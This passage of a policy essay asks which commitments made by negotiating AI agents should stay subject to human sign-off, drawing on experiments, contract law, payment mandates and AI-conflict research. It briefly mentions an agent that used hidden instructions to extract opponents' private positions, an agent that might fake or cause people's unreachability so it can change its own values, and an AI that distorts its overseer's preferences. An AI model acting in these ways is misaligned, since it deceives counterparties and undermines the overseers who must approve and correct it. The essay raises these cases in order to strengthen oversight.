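In Walmart's early negotiations, a person at the supplier still had to agree. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed people from both sides. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of Anthropic's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee received $100 to spend. For a week, Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them on the company's messaging system. The agents never asked anyone to approve a deal, although Anthropic noted that it did not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

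The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Each deal had two parties, so the average employee took part in 5.4. Unlike Walmart's buyers, the employees could have checked and approved their deals in a few minutes, and they would have had good reason to do so. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, apparently because the short interview had not covered his belongings.

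Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Employees did not know which model they had.

People whose agent was Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which matters when half the items sold for $12 or less. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller each time.

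The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant equally fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

This exposes a limit of human sign-off that closer attention would not fix. Someone asked to approve a sale at $38 sees the price but not the $65 that another agent would have got. They might have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, but they could not have spotted weak bargaining. A mandate with a minimum price of $60 would have prevented the $38 sale, but the owner would have needed to know what the broken bike was worth to set that minimum.

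The experiment was small, and the volunteers who took part had little reason to cheat a colleague. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the results, but it might in a harsher market.

A larger study comes closer to such a market. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by people from over 40 countries, according to PYMNTS's article on procurement. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, partly because opponents tended to walk away from an agent instructed to care only about winning. This is mildly reassuring about agents that bind themselves to large demands. But another successful agent used hidden instructions to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions.

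That trick is especially dangerous for an agent with a mandate, because the agent has to be given its own limits. AP2 sends the price ceiling to payment companies rather than the shop, but the agent might reveal it in conversation. A shop that would have accepted $150 for the shoes could then ask for $199, knowing that the mandate blocks only prices above $200. A company could reduce this risk by giving its negotiating agent a lower ceiling and keeping the real one in separate software, but it would lose some deals that it would have been glad to make.

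### Whether a deal binds if nobody saw it

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract that binds their principals, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted a version of the Act.

The programs do not need legal status of their own. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that American law attributes everything an AI agent does to a person or company, even when the agent acts in ways its user did not intend. If the copper manufacturer's agent accepts forty tonnes at three in the morning, the manufacturer has probably bought forty tonnes. Section 14 only prevents the manufacturer from objecting that nobody reviewed the purchase. Ordinary contract law still determines what the two sides agreed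 to and whether fraud or mistake undoes the contract.

The Act's drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. In their official comments, they recognised that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act more independently, and they left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

Section 10 of the Act, which covers errors, offers little help to someone whose own agent makes a bad purchase. It lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's program, if the program provided no way to prevent or correct it. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 might qualify, provided they report the mistake promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. The copper manufacturer would not qualify, because its software made the purchase and no individual typed anything wrong.

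Another part of section 10 may matter more for agents. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the consequences of any error the other would have caught by following it too. A court might treat AP2's checks as such a procedure. A shop that skipped them and shipped ten pairs of shoes could then have trouble enforcing the order against a buyer whose mandate allowed one. Where neither rule applies, the Act leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, where the exchange was still bound by a price 250 times the market rate.

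The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact in full or adapt. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the software's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, those actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

The Model Law adds that if one party's software does something that party could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on it if they knew this or should have known. If a manufacturer that always buys about forty tonnes of copper orders 4,000, the supplier should probably check before shipping. This rule is more generous to the manufacturer than section 14, which has no equivalent. It is harder to apply when the supplier's software accepts the order and nobody at the supplier sees it, because a court must then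 decide what the supplier should have known.

A mandate visible to the supplier would make such cases easier to resolve. A supplier that had seen a limit of fifty tonnes could hardly claim it believed the manufacturer wanted 4,000. The mandate would also count against the manufacturer if its agent bought forty tonnes it did not need, since the manager had approved purchases of up to fifty.

### Payments that can and cannot be reversed

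A buyer who pays by card can dispute the charge with their bank, for instance because they did not authorise it or the goods never arrived. If the bank agrees, it can take the money back from the shop through the card network. AP2's records are meant to help settle such disputes. They include the limits the buyer signed, so either side can use them to show whether the order stayed within those limits. But a buyer who regrets a $199 purchase may find it harder to get a refund, because the shop has evidence that they agreed in advance.

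Other payments are harder to undo. Nobody can reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer without the recipient's cooperation, and an instant bank transfer can be very hard to recover. AP2 allows for both, and its sample code includes a purchase using x402, a cryptocurrency payment protocol. A person can correct some of an agent's mistakes after a card payment, but the mandate for a final transfer has to prevent them, so it should set a lower spending limit, permit fewer recipients and expire sooner.

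An organisation might instead require several people to approve any large transfer that it cannot reverse. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, did this, yet thieves stole about $1.5 billion of its ether in February 2025. Each approver saw what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the funds.

Extra approvers help only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose each of three people has a one in ten chance of missing a fraudulent transfer. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on a screen showing the same false details, the second and third signatures add almost no protection. Such a screen could fool Bybit's approvers even if they were alert and careful, so measures against approval fatigue would not have been enough.

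AP2 deals with part of this problem. The shop signs the exact order, and both mandates contain a code calculated from it, so an agent cannot show the buyer one order and pay for another. But this protection depends on the trusted screen, because attackers who controlled what it displayed and signed could give the shop and the wallet valid signatures for an order the buyer had never seen.

Limits that a separate system enforces could still help. Software that allowed only transfers up to a set size, and only to approved wallets, might have stopped the theft at Bybit even after the approvers had signed, unless the thieves could alter that software too. Such limits can catch transfers that people were deceived into signing, but people are still needed to judge whether an allowed transfer is wise.

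### What a mandate keeps of human sign-off

A person who signs a mandate still decides what to buy and how much to risk. Claude Code's users seemed to judge questions of this kind better than single commands. The copper manufacturer also loses little while its manager is asleep, because the agent does not have to wait for an answer.

An approval signed in advance can't reflect anything that happens afterward. If the manager signs at five and a colleague emails at six to warn that the supplier has been shipping late, the agent will still buy unless someone withdraws the mandate. AP2's designers recommend the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. A mandate that lasts one night limits the damage from old information, but the manager must then sign about 250 a year, and may eventually approve the limits as carelessly as Claude Code's users approve commands.

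Carelessly signing a mandate also does more harm than carelessly approving a single purchase, because AP2 lets an agent reuse the mandate, for example once a month for up to a year within a total budget. The protocol also has the agent draft the limits that the person is asked to sign. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it will draft the wrong limits, and every later purchase within them will pass the checks.

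Mandates that are reasonable individually can also authorise too much in total. If three managers each authorise the purchase of fifty tonnes of copper, they have together authorised 150 tonnes, which may be more than the warehouse can hold. AP2's budget applies to one mandate at a time, so the company would need a separate limit on its total purchases, like the limits brokers must now enforce on their trading.

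Mandates work best for purchases because the price ceiling also caps most of the loss. They limit losses much less reliably for other commitments. A manager could authorise an agent in advance to refuse any price above a certain level, or to threaten to end all future business with a supplier. The agent could then bind the company as fast as its rivals, but it could also reach a deadlock with a supplier whose agent had a similar mandate. The company's loss would depend on what the supplier did next, which the mandate cannot cap.

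## Which commitments could be reserved for people

A mandate cannot cap the damage from a threat or a treaty, so an organisation could let its agents buy under mandates but reserve commitments like these for people. The reserved class has to be small, or approval fatigue will set in.

### A test for reserving a commitment

Whether to reserve a commitment depends on how much it would cost to undo, how much harm it could do to third parties, how often it arises, how much the company would lose by waiting, and whether rivals can check that the company keeps the rule. A simple inequality connects these questions. Human sign-off is worth its cost if

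b × c × H > D + R

Here b is the share of proposed commitments that are bad, c is the share of bad ones that the reviewer stops, and H is the harm left from a bad one after people have undone what they can. D is the average loss from waiting, and R is the cost of the reviewer's time. A commitment that is easy to cancel has a low H. A type that comes up every few minutes has a low c, because tired reviewers miss more. If rivals verifiably keep the same rule, D falls, because none of them can take the deal during the review.

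To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose copper costs $10,000 a tonne, so a 4 per cent discount on forty tonnes is worth $16,000. Suppose also that 2 per cent of such offers are bad, that a bad one costs $40,000 to put right, and that the manager would stop half of the bad ones. Sign-off then saves an average of $400 per offer. But if a quarter of the offers lapse before the manager answers, sign-off loses an average of $4,000 per offer, so the company should use a mandate instead.

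Now suppose the company is negotiating a three-year contract for 6,000 tonnes, worth $60 million. One such contract in twenty is bad and costs the company $3 million. A reviewer who stops half of the bad contracts saves an average of $75,000 per contract reviewed, while two days' delay and staff time cost perhaps $10,000. But if the reviewer stops only 5 per cent of the bad contracts, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands late in a session, the saving falls to $7,500, which is less than the review costs. Reserving a commitment for human approval therefore makes sense only if the company gives somebody time to read it.

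Nobody can estimate b, the share of commitments that are bad, for a disaster that has never happened, but the inequality still gives the value of b above which sign-off is worthwhile. If a bad commitment would do $1 billion of harm, the reviewer would stop half of the bad ones, and each review costs $10,000 in total, sign-off is worthwhile if more than one commitment in 50,000 is that bad.

The test can also mislead a company that counts only its own losses in H. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) starts from the principle that a commitment should bind only those who authorised it, and weights each party's standing by its stake in the outcome. Taken literally, the principle would require everyone affected to agree, which the paper recognises is demanding. Whoever lists the affected parties can leave somebody out. A manager's signature gives at most one company's consent, so when outsiders would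 bear most of the harm, a regulator has more reason than the company to decide which commitments to reserve for people.

### Six commitments compared

| Commitment | Can it be undone? | Harm to third parties | How often it arises | Loss from waiting | Can rivals check the rule? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine purchase | Yes, by reselling at a small loss | Small | Daily | Often the whole discount | Yes, from signed orders | Mandate |
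| Multi-year supply contract | Only by paying for release | Moderate | A few times a year | Usually small | Yes, from the signature | One person signs |
| Settlement of litigation | Rarely | Usually small | Rarely, except for insurers | Small unless the offer expires | Yes, from the signature | One person signs, with a mandate for small claims |
| Threat of retaliation | Only by losing credibility, and not at all if automated | Potentially very large | Rarely | Sometimes large | Partly | Two people sign, with no mandate |
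| Promise that binds a successor system | Not if it works as intended | Large for future managers and users | Rarely | Small, except in a race | Hardly | Two people sign, with an expiry date |
| Treaty | Sometimes, after notice | Large | Rarely | Usually small | Yes for ratification, less so for compliance | Ratification |

Supply contracts and settlements are fairly easy to reserve for people, since the agent can do all the negotiating and leave only the signature to a person. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly require a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle, although the client can authorise the lawyer in advance to accept certain offers. An insurer with thousands of small claims could likewise authorise its agent in advance, because a person who had to approve every settlement would soon stop reading them.

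A less familiar kind of commitment is a promise that binds an agent's successors. Suppose the copper agent promises a supplier that every later version of the agent will offer it first refusal. The company could break an ordinary contract and pay damages, but it loses that option if the agent builds the promise into its successor so that the successor cannot buy elsewhere. Switching off the original agent would not help. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes that withdrawing an agent's authority should prevent new uses of it but leave accepted promises in force. The company's later managers would inherit an obligation they had no part in making, so an expiry date matters as much as the signatures.

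Where the table calls for two people, they should work from separate sources of information, as Bybit's approvers did not.

### Whether threats deserve the stricter rule

A promise normally takes effect when the recipient agrees to it, and the recipient can release the maker if circumstances change. The target of a threat has agreed to nothing, and if the maker has automated the retaliation, neither side can call it off, even if both want to. The maker can also usually predict the burden of keeping a promise better than that of carrying out a threat.

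Promises are also easier to police than threats. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* sets out rules under which a promise generated by a model takes effect only through an agreed authorisation procedure. A marketplace can therefore reserve some promises for people by treating unsigned ones as void. Declaring a threat void does not stop an agent from carrying it out, so a company that reserves threats must keep the means of retaliation out of its agent's reach. For example, a person could hold the password needed to cut off a supplier's access to shared data.

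Threats and promises can be hard to tell apart. "We will stay if you cut the price" and "we will leave unless you do" may describe the same plan. It helps to ask what the company would do if it were not trying to influence anyone. Buying elsewhere because another supplier is cheaper is ordinary competition, and an agent should be free to mention it. Committing never to deal with the supplier again, when that would hurt both companies, is a threat. Commitments that are both promises and threats, such as a promise to an ally to retaliate against a third party, should fall under the rule for threats.

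The best argument against a stricter rule is that a company that is slow to threaten may be easy to bully. This matters when a rival can bind itself in seconds, although a company can prepare its most important threats before negotiations begin. Requiring a second approval before the agent carries out a threat would make the threat less credible, so approval at the start is probably enough for most commercial threats. The second approval is worth the lost credibility if carrying out the threat could kill people or ruin bystanders.

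On balance, threats deserve a stricter rule than promises. A company loses a deal if it wrongly blocks a promise, and some bargaining power if it wrongly blocks a threat. If it wrongly allows a threat, it can start a conflict that mostly harms people who had no say in it.

### What existing rules and proposals reserve

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. In general, the overseers decide when to step in, and the article does not require anyone to approve an action before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, apart from some policing and border uses. The Act's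 list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not ordinary purchasing, so Article 14 would not apply to the copper agent.

These rules do not apply yet. The obligations for most high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

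Singapore's framework for agentic AI comes closer to reserving a class of commitments for people. It calls for organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. The grounds it lists for a checkpoint are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits set by the user. A threat of retaliation would qualify on the first two. Each organisation decides what counts as high-stakes, so two competitors could both follow the framework and reserve different commitments.

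Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, recommend that an agent get explicit approval from its principal before committing to an irreversible or high-value transaction. They also note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, its own organisation cannot reverse it alone. Taken together, these points could mean reserving almost every contract for people. Reid and colleagues avoid this by letting the organisation define which actions are consequential, such as purchases above a certain value, and they accept that each pause for approval slows the process.

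Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start of several days of negotiation, and agrees to a price above the new limit. They propose that the agent seek confirmation before closing the deal, and that the marketplace add a clearance period in which the company could still intervene. A reviewer would need the authority to approve an agent's actions, roll them back or stop the agent. The framework also suggests keeping some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Practice matters for the commitments reserved for people, because someone who signs two supply contracts a year may have little experience of judging them.

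*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A component outside the AI model checks each legally significant act against rules that the responsible person approved beforehand. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it to another part of the system or escalate it to the responsible person. If that person approves, the component carries out exactly the act described in the request.

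The proposal also includes conjunction clauses, which require several separate approvals. Each party's component holds a share of the credential the act needs and releases it only if its own check allows the act. The act goes ahead once enough shares arrive, so its completion proves that the required number of parties allowed it. The paper's examples include large payments between government agencies and a class of military engagement requiring approval from both a commander and a legal officer.

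This proof does not show that anyone looked at a completed act, because a component can allow an act automatically under rules written months before. To reserve a class of commitments for people, the clause would have to make each component escalate them to a person. The system would record that person's name, so careless approvals could be traced. If escalations became too frequent, it would narrow an agent's scope or require a second approver. But Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture does not govern how well the person evaluates the request. They have not yet run their planned simulations to measure how much the safeguards reduce unlawful acts.

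### When consulting a person would not help

An AI that tries to do what its overseer wants has a reason to ask before doing anything irreversible. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined when this would fail to prevent a disastrous conflict. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

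In their analysis, two things have to go wrong. First, the AI must lack an ability it needs to cooperate, or misunderstand what its overseer wants from the bargaining. For example, it might not know how bad the overseer thinks a particular conflict would be, or how the overseer would want to approach a hard bargaining problem. Second, consultation must fail to correct the mistake.

Consulting a human overseer can fail if developers have already settled on a design that cannot disclose private information or make credible commitments. When a dispute later arises and the AI asks its overseer what to do, the peaceful options are no longer available. Consultation can also fail if the AI has unintentionally distorted its overseer's preferences, or if a catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to stop the AI from acting on a misunderstanding.

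A sign-off rule might appear to work even if the AI has distorted the overseer's preferences, because the overseer still reads the request and approves it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni therefore count a conflict as unendorsed if the principal would not have endorsed it on reflection when the AI was deployed, even if someone approved it at the time. A manager who has spent a year reading an agent's reports that a supplier is untrustworthy might sincerely approve a threat that they would have rejected at the start.

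The analysis describes possibilities without estimating their likelihood, but it suggests two changes to a reserved class. The class should include some early design decisions, such as which bargaining procedure an agent will use and whether it can bind its successors. The company should also write down its aims and the harms it wants to avoid before the agent starts work, so that a later reviewer can compare the request with something besides the agent's own account.

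### When nobody can answer

A rule that always requires approval can do harm if there is nobody to give it. DiGiovanni warned of this in 2026, using the example of a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than the original goal, so that anyone threatening the successor will target the new thing instead. For example, a company's agent might treat the destruction of a worthless digital token as slightly worse than the destruction of the company's data. If the scheme works, an extortionist targets the token, and the company loses nothing of value even if the extortionist carries out the threat. The successor should concede no more than it would have without the surrogate goal.

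Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, no one could approve a surrogate goal for the surviving AI, even though adopting one might prevent further destruction. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it is impossible to check with people.

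The exception would give an agent that wanted to change its values a reason to conclude that nobody could be reached, or even to cut the connection itself. The exception should therefore apply only when a system the agent does not control confirms that people are unreachable, and only to changes that people examined while they were still available.

Companies face a much milder version of the problem whenever a manager is on a plane. Suppose an agent receives an offer to settle a lawsuit. The offer expires at five o'clock on Friday, but the company's lawyer will not land until Saturday. The agent could refuse, wait or follow a default the lawyer set beforehand.

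Refusing keeps the decision with people and gives the other side a clear answer. It is the safest response to a new threat or a promise that binds a successor, because it leaves the company no more committed than before. It works badly when doing nothing is dangerous, as in DiGiovanni's example, or when the other side will not repeat the offer.

Waiting for human sign-off preserves the offer only if the other side agrees to wait. The agent should at least ask for an extension, which commits the company to nothing. In litigation the other side may well agree, since a trial would take far longer than a weekend's delay. A supplier with three other buyers has less reason to wait.

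A default lets the agent respond at once while still carrying out a person's decision. The lawyer might have told it to accept any settlement below $50,000, or to offer to pause the case for a week. The second instruction suits a reserved class better, because the lawyer can still choose on Saturday whether to settle or fight. An instruction to accept is a mandate, and if the company uses one whenever the lawyer is away, the class is no longer reserved for people.

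Rivals may also learn what the agent does by default when no person can be reached, and exploit it. If the agent accepts anything below $50,000 when its lawyer is away, the claimant can wait until then and ask for $49,000. For threats, the default should never be to retaliate, because a lost connection could then start a conflict, whether an enemy cut the line or a cable failed. Adopting a surrogate goal may be irreversible, so developers would have to approve that exception specifically instead of relying on a general instruction to keep options open.

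Deputies make all of this less necessary. If the company can reach each of three approvers within an hour 90 per cent of the time, and their absences are independent, it can reach all three within an hour only 73 per cent of the time, but at least two of them 97 per cent of the time. Requiring any two approvals instead of all three therefore makes absences much less likely to block an agreement. But a deputy still has to understand the request. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) lists as an open problem that, when agents have delegated to other agents many times and the original user is offline, no single person may be able to understand the full context in time.

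### Agreements that may be possible only early

So far, the worst result of waiting has been a lost discount or a worse bargaining position. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting could do far more damage, because some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. A homeowner can insure a house against lightning before a storm but not after lightning has struck it.

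Its main example is a deal between the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Suppose each country controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose also that, to both countries, each tenfold increase matters equally, so going from 10 to 100 units matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each country would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. An agreement to take 5,000 units each would give both countries fifty times that amount.

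The gains shrink as one side pulls ahead. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 1,600 units to it and 6 to China, so both would still accept an even split. Above about 92 per cent, the United States would prefer the gamble to an even split. Once it is certain of winning, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

The size of these gains depends on how much the two countries dislike risk. If they cared only about the average number of units, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the deal. Most governments would probably give up a lot to avoid losing nearly everything, but a leader confident of winning might not.

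Forethought recognises the danger of making enormous decisions before anyone understands them well. In the 1990s, for example, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums. Forethought suggests safeguards such as capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, and letting an agreed future AI model void deals that were unwise given what people could have known at the time. It would start with a small set of deals. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing deals between states, although it is unsure whether states could enforce them.

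This argues strongly against postponing every major commitment until people are wiser, but less strongly against human sign-off, because a deal can be made early without being made quickly. If the odds take five years to move from even to 92 per cent, two governments have time to negotiate and ratify an agreement, but if the odds move that far in two months, a ratification as slow as the Amsterdam Treaty's would come much too late. Legislatures could prepare by agreeing in advance to hold a quick vote without amendments, as Congress did for trade. They could also limit how long the first agreement lasts. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if an agreement is short, both sides may race to be stronger when it expires.

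The proposal conflicts most directly with a reserved class on enforcement. One of Forethought's suggestions is that each side give AI systems the authority to retaliate if the other breaks the deal, even when retaliation no longer makes sense. That would be both an automated threat and a promise that binds a successor system. People could approve the arrangement before switching it on, but they would have no say in any particular act of retaliation. Two governments should be very reluctant to accept this, given the risk of false alarms.

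### How rivals could keep the same rule

Competing companies have reason to drop sign-off even when all of them would be better off keeping it, so a reserved class is more likely to last if they adopt it together. They would first have to agree on what it contains. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can mean different things by the same word, including "authorised". One company might count a click on a phone as sign-off, while another might require a lawyer's written opinion. A shared rule should specify the kinds of commitment it covers, who may approve them and what that person must see. Any value threshold should apply to the total of related deals, or a company could avoid sign-off by splitting a $1 million contract into twenty purchases of $50,000.

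The companies could then make the signature a condition of the deal. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes shared records that link the agreed terms to each side's authority to accept them and the resources behind the commitment. The seller checks the buyer's evidence of authority before confirming. If the seller refused to proceed without the signature, an agent could not close a reserved deal alone. But according to the paper, these records are assertions by trusted systems and do not prove that the accounts behind them are honest. A company could also still pay someone to sign everything within seconds.

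A shared clearance period would reduce the reward for signing without reading. Suppose every supply contract on a marketplace becomes binding 24 hours after the agents agree on its terms, provided that a person on each side has signed by then. A company whose manager signs after two seconds would save some staff time but get the contract no sooner than one whose manager reads it for three hours. The marketplace would also have to stop the seller from accepting another offer during those 24 hours, or a rival could still take the deal.

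Auditors could examine a sample of deals and ask the people who signed them to explain the terms. In the copper example, a company that drops the rule while its rival keeps it gains 10. If auditors examine one deal in ten and always recognise a violation, the penalty has to be more than 100 to deter this, which is the entire gain the two companies were dividing. Exclusion from the marketplace might be a large enough penalty, but a modest fine would not be.

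Threats need a different check, because an agent can threaten a supplier without using the marketplace. A threat works only if its target knows about it, so the target could report any threat that arrived without two signatures. The marketplace could then penalise the company behind the agent, even if its managers did not know about the threat. This check would not reveal secret preparations for retaliation, and it relies on the target being willing to complain about a customer it may need.

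Governments would find it harder than companies to hold each other to a rule that people must sign certain commitments, because no marketplace can exclude a great power and few governments would let foreign auditors question the officials who approve their threats. They would probably have to begin with commitments that each government has its own reasons to reserve for people. Companies can do the same when a rival refuses to join. A company would soon drop the rule for routine purchases because of the losses from waiting, but on contracts worth $60 million it can afford to lose an occasional deal to a faster rival, as long as the person who signs stops enough bad ones.
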